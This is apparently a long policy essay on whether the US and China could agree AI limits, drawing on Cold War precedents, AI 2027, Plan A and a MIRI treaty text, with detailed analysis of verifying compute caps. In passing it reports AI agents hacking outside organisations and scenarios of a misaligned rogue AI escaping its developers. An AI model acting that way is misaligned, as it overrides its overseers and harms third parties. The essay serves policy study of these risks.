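A warning shot brings governments together only if it makes them fear the same thing, which doesn't happen in AI 2027. When the misbehaviour of OpenBrain's AI becomes public in October 2027, Congress issues subpoenas, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The intelligence agencies and the technology industry reply that America is in an arms race and has to win it. In August, when a small group of officials planned for a rogue AI, the agencies' main worry was that it might escape and ally with a foreign adversary in return for protection. Anyone with that worry will see a rogue AI as another reason to fear China. The scandal leads to a committee that oversees OpenBrain, but Washington still does not want a treaty.

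Something similar happened after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. In October, the US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommended against rushing to build the hydrogen bomb. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build one, and thought America could probably detect a foreign test without inspectors. President Truman reportedly asked his own advisers only whether the Soviets could build the weapon. They said yes, and on 31 January 1950 he ordered the work to continue. America tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb nine months later. No treaty restricted either country's testing until 1963.

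Alarm led to agreement much faster after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Governments adopted two conventions on 26 September. One requires countries to promptly notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other provides for countries to help each other in an emergency. The notification convention was in force by the end of October. Negotiators could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published on both subjects in the two years before the accident. But neither convention required countries to close reactors or meet a safety standard, and governments may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing each other's reports.

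After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, Truman responded to his rival's success by ordering work on the more powerful hydrogen bomb. After the Chernobyl accident, governments promised to report future nuclear accidents, which didn't require any of them to give up an advantage. An AI's escape from its developers would be partly an accident and partly a sign of a rival's success. If an AI escaped from an American company, Chinese officials would learn that American AI is hard to control, but also how much it can do. They could reasonably decide either to talk to Washington or to speed up their own AI development.

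### What followed the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and at the end Khrushchev had his reply broadcast on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between their capitals. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

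The Cuban missile crisis was not the only cause of the 1963 test ban treaty. Test ban talks had begun in 1958, after years of protest about fallout. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, America and Britain proposed a ban on the same three kinds of test (in the atmosphere, in space and underwater), and the Soviet Union turned it down. The crisis probably made Khrushchev readier to accept, but so did his quarrel with China, which was getting worse in the summer of 1963. An earlier war scare led to no arms agreement. In October 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union ended a pause in testing of nearly three years, American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin.

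Kennedy and Khrushchev also had nine calm months in which to negotiate, while neither country's weapons changed very much. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, nine months pass between the committee's vote in October 2027 and the treaty in July 2028, but superintelligence arrives before the treaty. A war scare during an intelligence explosion might therefore persuade both leaders to negotiate and still come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja, who rely on the threat of sabotage, could answer that sabotage gives diplomats more time by slowing AI projects, though that only helps if the sabotage doesn't start a war.

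### Being ahead and being behind

The superpowers first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when the two sides were nearly equal. At a summit in June 1967, when America had far more intercontinental missiles, President Johnson urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to agree to limits on missile defences, but Kosygin was not interested. The two governments agreed in 1968 to hold talks, then postponed them when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The talks began in November 1969, by which time the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in land-based missiles, and the two governments signed in May 1972.

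One of the agreements limited each country to two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors at each. The other froze the number of missile launchers for five years, which left America with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. It did not limit warheads, and both countries went on to add thousands by putting several on each missile. Parity was probably one reason for the deal, but satellites also let each side count the other's launchers by then, missile defence was expensive, and Moscow was worried about America's new friendship with China.

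Rivals can reach some agreements without parity. America had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. But that treaty banned only some tests and left the American lead in place. The limits that came with parity were on the weapons that decided who was ahead, and a cap on AI training would be a limit of that kind. America proposed such a limit from a position of strength in the 1946 Baruch Plan, which failed to win agreement. Countries have accepted one-sided limits after losing a war, as Germany did in 1919, but Germany soon began to evade them.

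In AI 2027, China makes its offers because it fears a permanent loss. Its shortage of chips means that it can't catch up. The Soviet Union was also behind at the time of Kosygin's refusal in 1967, but it preferred to build more missiles because it expected to catch up.

The real China does not seem to see its position that way. The US now lets it buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but in May 2026 *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that none had apparently arrived, because the Communist Party was restricting purchases. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still described a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was building its own chip industry and was probably many years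 behind.

A government that expected to lose permanently within two or three years would surely take every chip it could get. China's leaders may distrust American hardware, or they may expect a longer contest in which their own factories matter more. Either way, they are behaving more like Kosygin than the General Secretary in the story. They do worry about being cut off. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that China needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". A government with that worry wants access to chips from Washington, which is a different request from a joint pause.

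Aschenbrenner's condition is even further from being met. CSIS estimates the American lead in the most advanced models at months rather than years, so China has not yet had to decide whether to accept terms set by a United States that has already won.

### Voters, AI advisers and inspectors

Public pressure for arms control can be strong without deciding an election. In November 1982, a proposal for both superpowers to freeze their nuclear weapons won in eight of the nine American states that voted on it. Two years later Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. In December 1987 Reagan signed a treaty with Moscow abolishing a class of missiles. Protests for a freeze may have softened his position, but by then Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union, a change that American voters had not brought about.

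*Plan A* needs a president who wants a deal with China. Public alarm alone doesn't guarantee that, because voters who fear AI can also demand rules at home. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, expects the public to call for action if serious risks appear, and fears the result will be badly designed measures such as a ban on new data centres. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If Congress did that alone, America would have stopped advanced AI development without asking China for anything.

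The midterm elections of November 2026 did not push the president towards limits on AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, notes that the Republicans suffered setbacks and quotes Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, who thought Trump's basic approach to China was unchanged. About two weeks after the vote, Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that he would not allow international regulation of AI. A midterm is a weaker test of electoral pressure than the presidential campaign in *Plan A*, where the candidates argue mainly about AI.

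Persuasive AI advisers have no precedent. They also appear very late, because an AI able to talk two hostile governments into a treaty is already the kind of AI that an earlier treaty would have delayed. Officials on both sides now say they want people to stay in charge. In prepared remarks on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Leaders who meant this could still take an AI's advice, but they could hardly let two AI systems write the terms between themselves, as happens in AI 2027.

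Verification has affected what rivals limited more than whether they negotiated. The 1963 ban covered nuclear tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. A ban on underground tests failed, largely because the Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year and America wanted at least seven. In 1972 the two sides limited launchers, which their satellites could count. But being able to detect violations doesn't lead a government to negotiate if it would rather win. Fermi and Rabi thought that America could detect a foreign hydrogen bomb test, and Truman went ahead with developing the bomb anyway.

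The tools for verifying limits on AI are at an early stage. IFP recommends that the American government and industry build prototypes, set up hardware for testing them and construct a fully verifiable data centre. If IFP is right that this work is still needed, Washington and Beijing could not quickly agree on a strict limit that both could check, even if both wanted one.

### Three summits in 2026

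AI played a small part when Trump visited Beijing in May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and a return visit by Xi Jinping in the autumn. According to CSIS, Trump's remarks afterwards suggested the two had discussed little about AI except shared safety standards, and his trade representative said they had not discussed chip controls. China then announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI but gave no date, and Washington at first announced nothing similar. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) described a shared worry that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse the technology.

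OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months later, in July, so the attack cannot have led to the dialogue, but it did change the debate in America. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that their internal models had hacked other organisations. Both paused training and largely restarted it after improving their safeguards. The letter from AI company employees that encouraged Kokotajlo gathered more than 1,300 signatures. IFP found that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims, but IFP still thought the risks were serious enough for the government to prepare.

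The American government had by then begun to control the release of new models through what the Center for American Progress calls a secret, de facto licensing system. The government also used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks. This is the best evidence from 2026 that frightening AI can change the behaviour of an administration that dislikes regulation. But the change was domestic, and it applied to American models while exempting Chinese open-weight ones.

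On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Truman gave almost the same reason in 1950. The Center for American Progress points out that the remark can be read hopefully, as implying that a willing China might change the American position. China's own condition, set out on state television, was that the two sides first separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition.

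Later that month the two governments discussed AI during their economic and trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Xi then came to Washington, and Berkowitz's Axios report, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), said that a new dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI". They set up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, but neither passage mentions a limit on what anyone may build.

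The July attack probably influenced what the governments agreed to talk about more than whether they talked. China had already announced the dialogue in May, and two leaders who planned to meet four times in a year needed things to announce. But one would expect governments to want a channel for reporting incidents after a serious one, and the Center for American Progress had recommended an "AI red phone" and a technical briefing for the Chinese on the attack. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced the plan for an incident line before the two presidents sat down, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

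The Center for American Progress had also hoped that the two sides would define a genuine security threat, promise to publish their research on controlling AI, and set up a group to work on slowing development. The announced terms include the channel and a date for the next exchange, but none of these three measures.

The third summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, around a meeting of Pacific leaders. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department again restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that, on the day of the summit, the presidents still had to settle the details of the incident channel they had agreed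 on in September.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. He named no limits. In a speech that morning, quoted in News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI." He called the technology "almost completely good", though he mentioned "bad elements" that needed careful management. A president who says this could still want a hotline, but it is hard to imagine him signing the treaty in *Plan A*.

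The nearest thing to a limit emerged a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is broader than the understanding that Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, VOA found no mention of the new agreement in any written statement from the talks, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. Bessent also stressed that it had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. He argued that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

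By November 2026, the two governments had a dialogue, a planned channel and an unwritten rule about military operations. The 1963 hotline and the 1986 notification convention were similar agreements, which helped governments share information without limiting their capabilities. Such agreements are worth having, and they can come shortly before stronger ones, as the hotline did about six weeks before the test ban. But in 1963 negotiators already had a treaty text and a way to verify compliance.

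The events of 2026 do not refute the scenarios, because the pressures to negotiate were weaker than in the scenarios. There was no threat of war over AI and no decisive lead, and the hacking of a few organisations is a small shock compared with the robot attacks in RAND's exercise. Speaking to VOA about military AI, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said that mistakes would keep killing people until a catastrophic error "forces everyone to reconsider". He may be right, but what happened in 1949 suggests that governments can respond to a shock by deciding to go faster.

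### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a scenario reaches its treaty in five steps: a serious incident happens while there is still time, both governments see it as a shared danger, both are willing to negotiate in the same period, they agree on limits and inspections, and both get the deal approved at home. If, for illustration, each step has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Counting the events of July 2026 as the first step would raise it only to 24%.

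The result depends heavily on the probability assigned to each step. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance, the whole chain has a 33% chance, and at 90% per step it has a 59% chance. A sceptic can also make any event look hopeless by dividing it into more steps, since ten steps at 70% come to less than 3%. But one step can make the next much more likely. Two governments frightened of the same thing might accept inspections they would otherwise reject. If the first two steps stay at 70% and the last three rise to 90%, the total is about 36%.

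There may also be other routes to a deal, such as a war scare or a gradual extension of the talks that began in 2026. If three routes were independent and each had a 17% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 42%. But they are unlikely to be independent, because every route has to end with limits that both sides can check and approval in both capitals. If the three routes share those two steps, the chance of a deal is about 35%, and adding more routes could never raise it above 49%.

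## How do the imagined treaties deal with cheating?

Any strict limit on AI needs terms that both governments can check. *AI 2027* and *Plan A* both assume that each government will cheat if it can. Neither expects inspectors to find every chip, so the treaties they imagine aim to leave so few chips hidden that a secret project would be too slow to matter.

### Four ways of checking

In an appendix to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues compare four ways for the United States and China to check on each other. One is that intelligence agencies could use spies, satellites and hacking to look for large training runs. This needs no cooperation from the other side, but the group thinks it is the easiest method to defeat, because a country with very tight security might keep a run secret.

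The two countries could also switch their AI chips off. This is the most reliable option because inspectors would only have to confirm that the machines were not running, but both countries would lose the use of most of their compute. Each would still assume that the other had a few hidden clusters. A cluster with 5% of the earlier compute could do research only about 5% as fast, which might be tolerable for a while. In the long run, the country that was better at smuggling and spying would gain the advantage.

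Hardware-enabled mechanisms let countries keep using their advanced chips. Each country registers these chips with the other, and a device attached to each chip reports whether the chip's computations break the treaty. Both sides help design the devices, watch the installation and send inspectors to look for tampering. The design resembles an existing proposal, FlexHEG, which puts the chip and the device in a secure box.

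A hidden cluster matters less under this arrangement than under a shutdown. The big monitored data centres keep making progress, so a small secret one cannot overtake them, even if they run safer and less capable AI at first. In a shutdown, the secret cluster would be the only one in the world still advancing, so enforcing that stricter treaty would require finding more of the chips.

The fourth method is to ask officials whether their government is cheating and use AI to detect lies. Current lie detectors work badly, though AI researchers might invent better ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect politicians to resist this method because they would lose the ability to lie.

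In the story, AI systems work out how to make monitoring devices tamper-resistant, and they "seem confident" that a fairly aggressive scheme could work. This is a large assumption, and the approach could not be used for a treaty meant to prevent superhuman AI researchers, because those researchers would have to exist before they could design the inspections. Governments would also have to trust the AI systems that designed the devices, and in the race ending the systems on both sides are misaligned. The story's actual treaties go further and leave enforcement to another AI, Consensus-1.

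### How *Plan A* counts and watches the chips

In *Plan A*, people have to build the verification system before AI can build it for them. According to *Executive summary*, a reader's outline of the plan, countries first declare their compute, and then the whole world pauses new training runs while data centres keep serving customers. After long negotiations, training resumes under the rules on open research.

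In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that the two governments begin with new chips, because only a few companies, including Nvidia and Huawei, design them, and only a few factories, belonging to TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, can make them. The governments order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and they place auditors in the factories to check compliance. Alexander considers this a tighter version of existing controls, with both countries taking part in the audits.

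The governments then look for existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records should lead to many of the others. Once the governments have found nearly all the chips, they move them to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Auditors from the other country check that the monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. This equipment would take one to two years to get ready.

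He reports that the AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5% of existing chips. He also makes a different claim, that America could be confident of auditing at least 98.5% of *China's* chips. A reader's comment on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the underlying estimate that, if America carried out the plan competently, a Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the *world's* AI compute without giving America unambiguous evidence. The group gives that range an 80% chance of containing the true figure.

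In *AI 2027*, China owns 12% of the world's compute in 2026. At that share, 1.4% of the world's compute would equal nearly 12% of China's. The share of the world's compute is the better measure of whether a secret project could outpace everyone else, but a US senator who had heard that inspectors would see 98.5% of China's chips might feel misled. The group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

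In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo and his interviewer estimate that the first monitoring hardware would cost several billion dollars. After that, monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre ($10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion one), which is much cheaper than switching the chips off.

Kokotajlo prefers open research to visits by government auditors because a company could misbehave for a month between monthly visits, and a few auditors might mistake dangerous work for harmless safety research. If the data centre's research logs appeared online in real time, rival companies and foreign governments could check them for problems immediately.

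### A stricter treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full treaty text by researchers at MIRI, which is useful to compare with the two stories. It proposes a halt that could last for decades. The treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

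The upper limit on training compute is about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous AI, and because better algorithms and data will allow training runs of the same size to produce more capable models. People could still use existing AI models.

No one could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the upper limit. Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity consumption, informants and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Devices built into the chips might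 later replace some inspection visits.

This limit would not stay safe for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years, and by the third year even one chip would be too many. The treaty therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, though it allows work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

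The treaty and *Plan A* tolerate very different amounts of hidden compute. The AI Futures Project's median estimate for a secret Chinese project is the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, before accounting for the chance of discovery. In theory, that many chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 20 minutes. *Plan A* accepts this because the monitored projects would have far more compute. Scher and colleagues reject that reasoning because they think the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

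### How much time do hidden chips need?

Suppose a country hides 1.5% of the chips that exist when the treaty begins. A training run would take about 67 times as long (1/0.015) on the hidden chips as on the full stock, so a three-month run would take almost 17 years.

Better algorithms shorten the wait. If the hidden share is *s* and algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years the hidden chips do as much useful work as *s* × *g*ᵗ of the original stock. They match the full stock's original rate when this equals 1, which gives

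*t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*)

For a hidden share of 1.5% and a threefold yearly gain, the answer is 4.2/1.1, or about 3.8 years.

| Hidden share of chips | How many times slower at the start | Years to match the original rate, threefold yearly gain | Years to match it, sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 1.5% | 67 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 20 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 12% | 8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

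If algorithms improve threefold a year, finding nine tenths of the remaining hidden chips delays a cheater by about 2.1 years, regardless of how many chips remain. Slowing algorithmic progress can cause a longer delay. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, a cluster with 1.5% of the chips would need more than ten years to make up for having fewer chips.

Several of the assumptions favor the cheater. The calculation assumes that a secret project can improve its algorithms at full speed, although researchers need compute to test their ideas. If, as Kokotajlo guesses, ten times the compute makes research about three times faster, a project with 1/67 as much compute would do research about seven times more slowly, and its wait would be about 28 years instead of 3.8. The calculation also assumes that no chips wear out, that no one who knows about the project reveals it, and that the monitored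 projects make no progress.

Other assumptions favour the inspector, namely that the hidden stock never grows and that progress is steady. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar discovery would shorten the wait by about 1.8 years, perhaps with little warning. A cheater might also not need to match the original rate, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI requires.

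Open research weakens one of the inspector's main advantages, because a secret project can use the work that monitored companies publish instead of repeating it. *Additional research for Plan A* argues that algorithms spread to secret projects but chips do not, so its plan lets compute grow while tightly restricting new algorithms. Hidden chips then become a shrinking share of the total. But governments have to keep restricting algorithms for as long as the deal lasts, which is harder than counting chips.

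Timing matters at least as much. Aschenbrenner, who doubts that any such treaty would hold, is considering a period when algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient in a year. If a hidden cluster with 1.5% of the chips could somehow keep up that pace, it would match the original stock in a little over four months. He is pessimistic and the AI Futures Project relatively optimistic partly because they are considering different moments. The group says that secret projects would be much more worrying if the deal began deep into an intelligence explosion. In its story, the deal comes a year before AI can fully automate coding.

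Kokotajlo also responds to people who fear small secret projects. He argues that if a tiny cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the giant data centres could do it in a few months, so anyone who believes this should be even more alarmed about the race. He is right that the two fears go together. His argument strengthens the reasons for wanting a treaty, but a treaty made under those conditions would still be unlikely to hold.

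### Cheating in the open

A government can break out of the treaty openly by expelling the inspectors and using all the chips it had registered. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their detection methods cannot prevent this, so they rely on diplomacy and sanctions, followed if necessary by action to disrupt the offender's project. They also concede that keeping the chips makes a breakout quicker than if countries had dismantled both the chips and the factories, in which case rebuilding might take a decade or more.

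In *Plan A*, cheating becomes more dangerous as countries build more data centres. Kokotajlo gives the example of a world that is one year from superintelligence in 2029 but, because it has accumulated more compute, perhaps one month from it in 2033. As a safeguard, countries threaten to destroy each other's new data centres.

Kokotajlo's interviewer, drawing on a point by Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, argued that this threat is weaker than nuclear retaliation. If America destroyed China's chips, China would destroy America's, and both economies would suffer. By the mid-2030s the whole economy would depend on those chips, so an American president might let a violation pass. Kokotajlo replied that the economic damage is deliberate, because it stops governments from using the threat in a quarrel over tariffs. He said they would still carry it out if they thought a rival was about to gain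 complete power over them.

He admits it could fail in less clear cases. In his example, a new American president who is enthusiastic about AI decides that the companies have found a safe route to superintelligence and tells them to go ahead. Other governments are unconvinced, but they think things will probably turn out well and are "too chicken" to wreck the world economy. If the companies are wrong, the treaty has failed even though everyone could see what was happening.

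Davidson would rather ban new data centres and let algorithms improve. A country that abandoned the treaty would have to spend time building data centres before it could race at full speed. Kokotajlo said he would be very happy with such a plan, though he worries that nobody can reverse progress in algorithms. Better algorithms would also help a hidden cluster. In the calculation above, raising the yearly gain from threefold to sixfold cuts the wait from 3.8 years to 2.3. Davidson's version therefore slows open cheating but speeds up secret cheating, so the better choice depends on which a government fears more.

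### How much of the technology exists

Governments could start the simplest checks now. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite images with company announcements and finds discrepancies, so official construction timetables are not enough on their own. Satellite images can show that a large building exists, but not what its chips are computing.

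Detecting some kinds of cheating requires on-site inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this method as ready to use and as having the strongest precedent in existing treaties. But inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The same survey quotes Brundage and colleagues, who consider the most demanding kind of audit "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Such an audit would combine surprise visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception.

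Export controls could bring some verification tools into use before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes remote video inspection of data centres as relatively established. A newer method would check where a chip is by timing its replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within one millisecond cannot be more than 150 kilometres away. Enforcing export rules with such methods would test them for a later agreement, but under easier conditions, because one country would be checking on buyers rather than two rivals checking on each other.

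The hardest technical task is to learn what a rival's chips are doing without learning the rival's secrets. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya proposes devices that record the traffic on a data centre's network. The inspecting country receives only a hash of each record, a short code that does not reveal the record's contents but would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The inspecting country later picks some records at random, and the data centre's owner must load them into a sealed computer. The computer repeats the work and reports only the answer to a question both sides agreed on in advance, such as whether the chips were serving customers with an approved model.

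Random checks can be sparse and still catch a large violation. If inspectors examine one record in 10,000 and a forbidden project produces 50,000 records, the chance that they examine none of the project's records is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Because a cheater has to evade every check, Cankaya thinks an imperfect system is enough if it makes the likely punishment outweigh the likely gain.

Cankaya's design needs no new kinds of chip and should fit existing data centres. He hopes to install it within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. Kokotajlo's figure of 0.1–1% for new data centres depends on engineers reaching that 1% target. Cankaya thinks cameras, sensors or guards will have to protect the equipment for the foreseeable future, since no seal is certain to reveal tampering by a capable government. He calls the paper a draft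 and asks security experts to find its mistakes.

One part of such a system may be close to a first demonstration. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) specifies a device for a data centre's network connections that contains no processor both sides have to trust. It estimates that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But *Fides*, an open-source test project for *Plan A*'s network monitors, relays a progress report by the hardware firm Amodo Design on 17 pieces of engineering that the plan needs. The tallies add up to 18, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but most of the work had not begun or was not on track.

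A first working system therefore seems possible within one to two years if governments fund it, but that timeline seems optimistic for a system that two hostile intelligence services would accept. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work on a way to check material from dismantled nuclear weapons without revealing how the weapons were built. Engineers produced prototypes, but the project ended in 2002 and the governments never used the system. A government that wanted a deal in 2029 would be wise to start testing well before then.

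### Ideas and secrets

All these devices check chips, but some dangerous research needs few chips. A researcher could find a much more efficient algorithm with modest experiments, or discover a kind of AI that does not need big data centres. Scher and colleagues say their treaty would not be robust to the second possibility. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for enforcing AI agreements, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether ordinary graphics cards could be used to break a treaty.

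Scher and colleagues would enforce their ban on research by monitoring the people with the skills to do it, who they estimate number only in the thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar one would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. Some of this is practical, but a conversation between two researchers leaves much less evidence than a data centre does. Scher and colleagues recognise that tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government, though they consider uncontrolled superintelligence a greater threat to freedom.

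Under *Plan A*, approved researchers work in public, so companies have fewer secrets for inspectors to expose. Without that rule, governments would need much better devices, because a stolen algorithm may fit on a few pages.

*How to Catch a GPU* also leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and considers only whether the technology can work. Those problems could easily determine whether verification works in practice. For example, a company may refuse to admit foreign inspectors even to a data centre where they could learn very little.

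### When the alarm goes off

A monitoring system can detect that a record doesn't match its hash, but not whether the cause was cheating, faulty software or a stray cosmic ray. Cankaya warns that if governments treat every error as a violation, false alarms will destroy the agreement, but if they get used to errors, a cheater can blame a malfunction. Suppose inspectors check 100,000 records a day and one check in a million goes wrong by accident. They would have about 36 false alarms a year, and a real violation might be mistaken for another. Cankaya therefore wants long testing beforehand and an agreed procedure in which the owner reveals more and more information until both sides know the cause.

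Even clear evidence may not settle a dispute quickly. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space and admitted the violation only in 1989. The treaty survived, and the radar never went into operation, but the dispute lasted six years. If efficiency tripled each year, a cluster with 1.5% of the world's chips would match the computing power of the world's original stock in less than four years.

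In the same interview, Kokotajlo said that he worries less about hidden chips or faulty devices under *Plan A* than about regulators who can see everything and still approve something dangerous. Companies have good reasons to present their work as safe, and a government that wants the economic benefits has a motive to believe them. Open research helps because a rival company can dispute a safety claim before the regulator decides. He advises anyone who is very afraid of this mistake to support a shutdown instead. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, regulators would still have to judge which research is dangerous, but they would mostly be checking how many chips are in a building and how large a training run is, which wishful thinking is much less likely to distort.

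## What do Western scenarios assume Chinese leaders would accept?

Inspectors can only enforce limits that both governments have accepted. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo's group write from the American side, so they are guessing what China would accept in every treaty they imagine. Their guesses differ, but both assume that China's leaders believe superintelligence is coming, or will believe it in time to act. But official Chinese statements from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe AI as a technology to spread through the economy.

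### Three pictures of Beijing

| Work | What China's leaders believe | What they want | Who decides | What they accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | At first, that factories matter more than software; from mid-2026, that they cannot afford to lose the AI race | To catch up, and later to stop the race before they lose it | The General Secretary, under pressure from hawks and doves | A pause, for which they offer large concessions; later, a treaty that AI systems draft |
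| *Situational Awareness* | That superintelligence will be decisive | To win, or failing that to survive | The Party, acting as one | The winner's terms, once they cannot win |
| *Plan A* | That AI is moving too fast and may escape control | Time, American research and an enforced tie | Xi Jinping, with regulators under him | Inspectors and open research, if America accepts them too |

The General Secretary in AI 2027 starts out sceptical. He has long wanted to build up manufacturing and avoid "American post-industrial decadence", and he distrusts software companies. In mid-2026 hawks in the Party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the AI race. He nationalises AI research, makes the companies share their discoveries, and builds a huge data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By the end of the year more than 90% of China's new AI chips go there.

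In AI 2027, China's spies think they can steal a leading American system only once, so the leadership debates whether to take the current one or wait for a better one. It waits, and steals Agent-2 in February 2027. Even the doves in the leadership are aggressive by ordinary standards, and that August they suggest another theft, perhaps by breaking into a data centre.

In the best-known scenario in which China's leaders become convinced that superintelligence is near, the General Secretary's change of mind leads first to a crash programme and a theft. China approaches American diplomats only about a year later, when racing has failed and new export restrictions have worsened its position. This sequence matters for anyone who hopes to bring China into negotiations by convincing its leaders in the same way.

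Aschenbrenner says much less about arguments inside the Party. He expects China to steal what it can, build on an enormous scale and negotiate only once it has lost. *Plan A* portrays the friendliest Chinese government of the three, but its leaders have to become afraid before they accept an agreement.

### What Beijing says it wants

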